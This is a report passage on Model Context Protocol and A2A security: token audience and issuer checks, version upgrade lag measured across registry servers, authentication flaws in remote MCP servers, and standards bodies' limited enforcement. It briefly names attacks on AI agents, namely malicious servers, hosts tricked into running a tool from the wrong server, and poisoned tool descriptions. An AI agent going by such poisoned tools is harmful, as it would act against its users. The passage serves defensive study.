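The framework that Model Context Protocol (2025) lists among the March 2025 changes uses OAuth, a common standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account at another without sharing a password. The June revision addressed the use of genuine tokens at the wrong service by requiring clients to name the intended server when they request a token, so that a malicious server can't obtain one that works elsewhere. Under the current rules, a server MUST also refuse tokens issued for other services. That rule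 would have protected Maria's salary history if the payroll agent had been an MCP server that followed it.

The check added in July 2026 deals with confusion between login services. An MCP client may use dozens of servers, each with its own login service, and a dishonest service could trick the client into handing over a login code that an honest one had issued. The client must now record which service it chose, compare that with the name in the reply, and stop if the two differ.

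But including the name is only a recommendation (SHOULD) for login services. If the name is missing and the chosen service hasn't declared that it always sends one, the client proceeds. The maintainers face the same choice as the mail service with 60% signed messages, because rejecting every reply without a name would lock out users of honest services that haven't upgraded. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) states that a later version is expected to make the name compulsory. Announcing the change in advance gives operators time to prepare, provided the maintainers go through with it.

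The same document still describes authorisation as OPTIONAL, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) did in March 2025. Servers on the web that support authorisation SHOULD follow the framework. The strict requirements about tokens and issuers therefore apply only to operators who have chosen both to support authorisation and to follow the framework.

Making login optional is sensible because a public weather service has nothing to protect with one, and a local server can get its credentials from the computer it runs on. A better rule would require login for any server that reads private data or changes something, but a client can't easily identify those servers without trusting their own descriptions.

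### A break in compatibility

The maintainers of Model Context Protocol have shown that they will break compatibility when they see a good enough reason. The July 2026 version removed the opening handshake and sessions, mainly to let operators spread requests over many computers. As a result, old and new programs can't communicate unless one of them supports both versions. In announcing the release candidate, the maintainers called this a change that "needed a clean break" and said that such breaks should not become normal.

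Model Context Protocol maintainers must now deprecate a feature at least twelve months before removing it, and they keep a public list of deprecated features. This protects developers from sudden changes but also keeps weak features available for longer. For example, the maintainers replaced HTTP+SSE, an older connection method, in March 2025, but it was still in the specification in July 2026, when another year's notice began.

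Another new rule, which may do more for security, prevents a proposed change to the standard from becoming final until the official test suite includes a matching test. The maintainers use the same suite to grade the official SDKs. Since most MCP applications use those SDKs, a test can affect far more software than a sentence in the specification, though it won't affect servers whose operators never install the update.

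### How far deployed servers lag

Wang and colleagues measured the delay by drawing 1,000 random entries from the official MCP registry and contacting each server on 24 October and 24 November 2026. They sent one request in the new format and one in the old, without logging in or using any tools.

| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old format only | 499 | 400 |
| Both formats | 98 | 123 |
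| New format only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required, format unknown | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable or unclear | 82 | 176 |

Among servers whose format was visible, the share that accepted only the old format fell from 79.7% to 72.9%, partly because some of those servers stopped responding. Of the 422 servers that used only the old format in October and still gave a usable answer in November, 27 (6.4%) had added the new one. Sixteen of those 27 were under a single domain, which suggests that one operator upgraded them together.

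At 6.4% a month, half of the old-format servers would upgrade in about ten and a half months. Without that one domain, the rate was 2.7%, and upgrading half of the servers would take about 25 months. One month of data is too little for a reliable forecast, but the difference shows how much the pace depends on a few operators.

Recently listed servers also contributed to the delay. At least 581 of the 1,000 entries first appeared in the registry more than about four weeks after the new specification came out, which leaves at most 419 older entries. Since 499 servers accepted only the old format in October, at least 80 of them must have been listed recently, though some of those may have existed before their owners listed them.

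Some servers are several versions behind. Of the 523 that answered an old-format request in November, 338 used the November 2025 version, and 17 still used the original 2024 version. A server on an old version isn't necessarily insecure, since its operator can add a login anyway. The sample is also weak evidence about servers that require a login, because many of those didn't reveal their format.

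The Agentic AI Foundation notes that GitHub and Cloudflare supported the new version early, and that the official SDKs remain compatible with older programs, so most server developers don't need to change anything to stay connected. This compatibility is convenient, but it removes the main reason to upgrade. Wang and colleagues advise clients that want to reach most servers to keep supporting the old format. These clients can still use the new login checks, because they perform the checks themselves when they communicate with the login service.

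Experience with other software suggests that operators will wait for a deadline. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 51 Python applications, 49 of which still worked with version 2 of the language about eight years after version 3 came out. They cite another study in which most developers who depended on a retired language model switched only after it had stopped working.

### Optional logins and faulty ones

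*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined login on 7,973 live servers found through search engines that index internet-connected devices. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools, 29% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and 30.45% used OAuth.

The standard makes login optional, so the open servers can all comply with it. Most of those the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was an internal customer database that its owner had exposed by mistake, with more than 5,000 records of names, addresses and phone numbers. A login requirement might have prompted the owner to check the server, though the owner had never meant to publish it.

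Servers that required a login also had flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common kind affected 96.6% of them and involved dynamic client registration, which lets an unknown client sign itself up automatically. The researchers chose only servers that offered this feature, so the percentage doesn't apply to all OAuth servers. MCP's maintainers deprecated dynamic client registration in July 2026 in favour of a description that each client publishes at its own web address, but login services may keep supporting the old feature for older clients.

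### What the standards bodies require

A2A has not gone as far as MCP on this point. It lets publishers sign their Agent Cards but doesn't require it, so a client that accepted only signed cards would lose every honest agent whose card is unsigned. A client that finds an unsigned card in a catalogue usually can't tell whether the firm named on it signs all its cards, because A2A has no announcement like the one DMARC provides for email. The operator of a large catalogue could solve this by listing only signed cards, much as Gmail required bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Signing would not fix the weaknesses that Lotfi and colleagues found even when the protocol is followed in full.

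MCP has a comparable gap when two servers offer similar tools. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, point out that the standard doesn't require a check that ties each tool to its provider. They tested several ways a host might choose between servers and measured how often it ran a tool from the wrong one.

Only two of the standards efforts described here, MCP and A2A, have published specifications with binding rules for agents. Both are at the Linux Foundation. Even a MUST requirement binds only people who want to claim compliance. The foundation doesn't inspect the servers people put online, and it can't fine their operators.

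Other bodies are at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, but NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. The IETF proposals on MCP security and on carrying a user's identity between A2A agents are drafts, which anyone can submit and which have no official standing unless the IETF adopts and publishes them. None of this work requires the operators of agents and servers to adopt any protection.

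Hosting companies can impose a login requirement sooner. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) tested servers from two registries and found that 53 of the 56 reachable servers hosted by Smithery required a login, compared with 10 of 20 hosted elsewhere. Smithery handles login at a shared gateway in front of its customers' servers, so individual developers don't have to set it up. The sample is small, and careful developers may also prefer Smithery, but the gateway is the more likely explanation for such a large difference.

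The gateway makes it harder to check servers for poisoned tools. Sohail's scanner had no login, so it couldn't read the tool descriptions on any of the Smithery servers. It could examine only seven of the 76 reachable servers in the study, and it found no poisoned descriptions on those seven.
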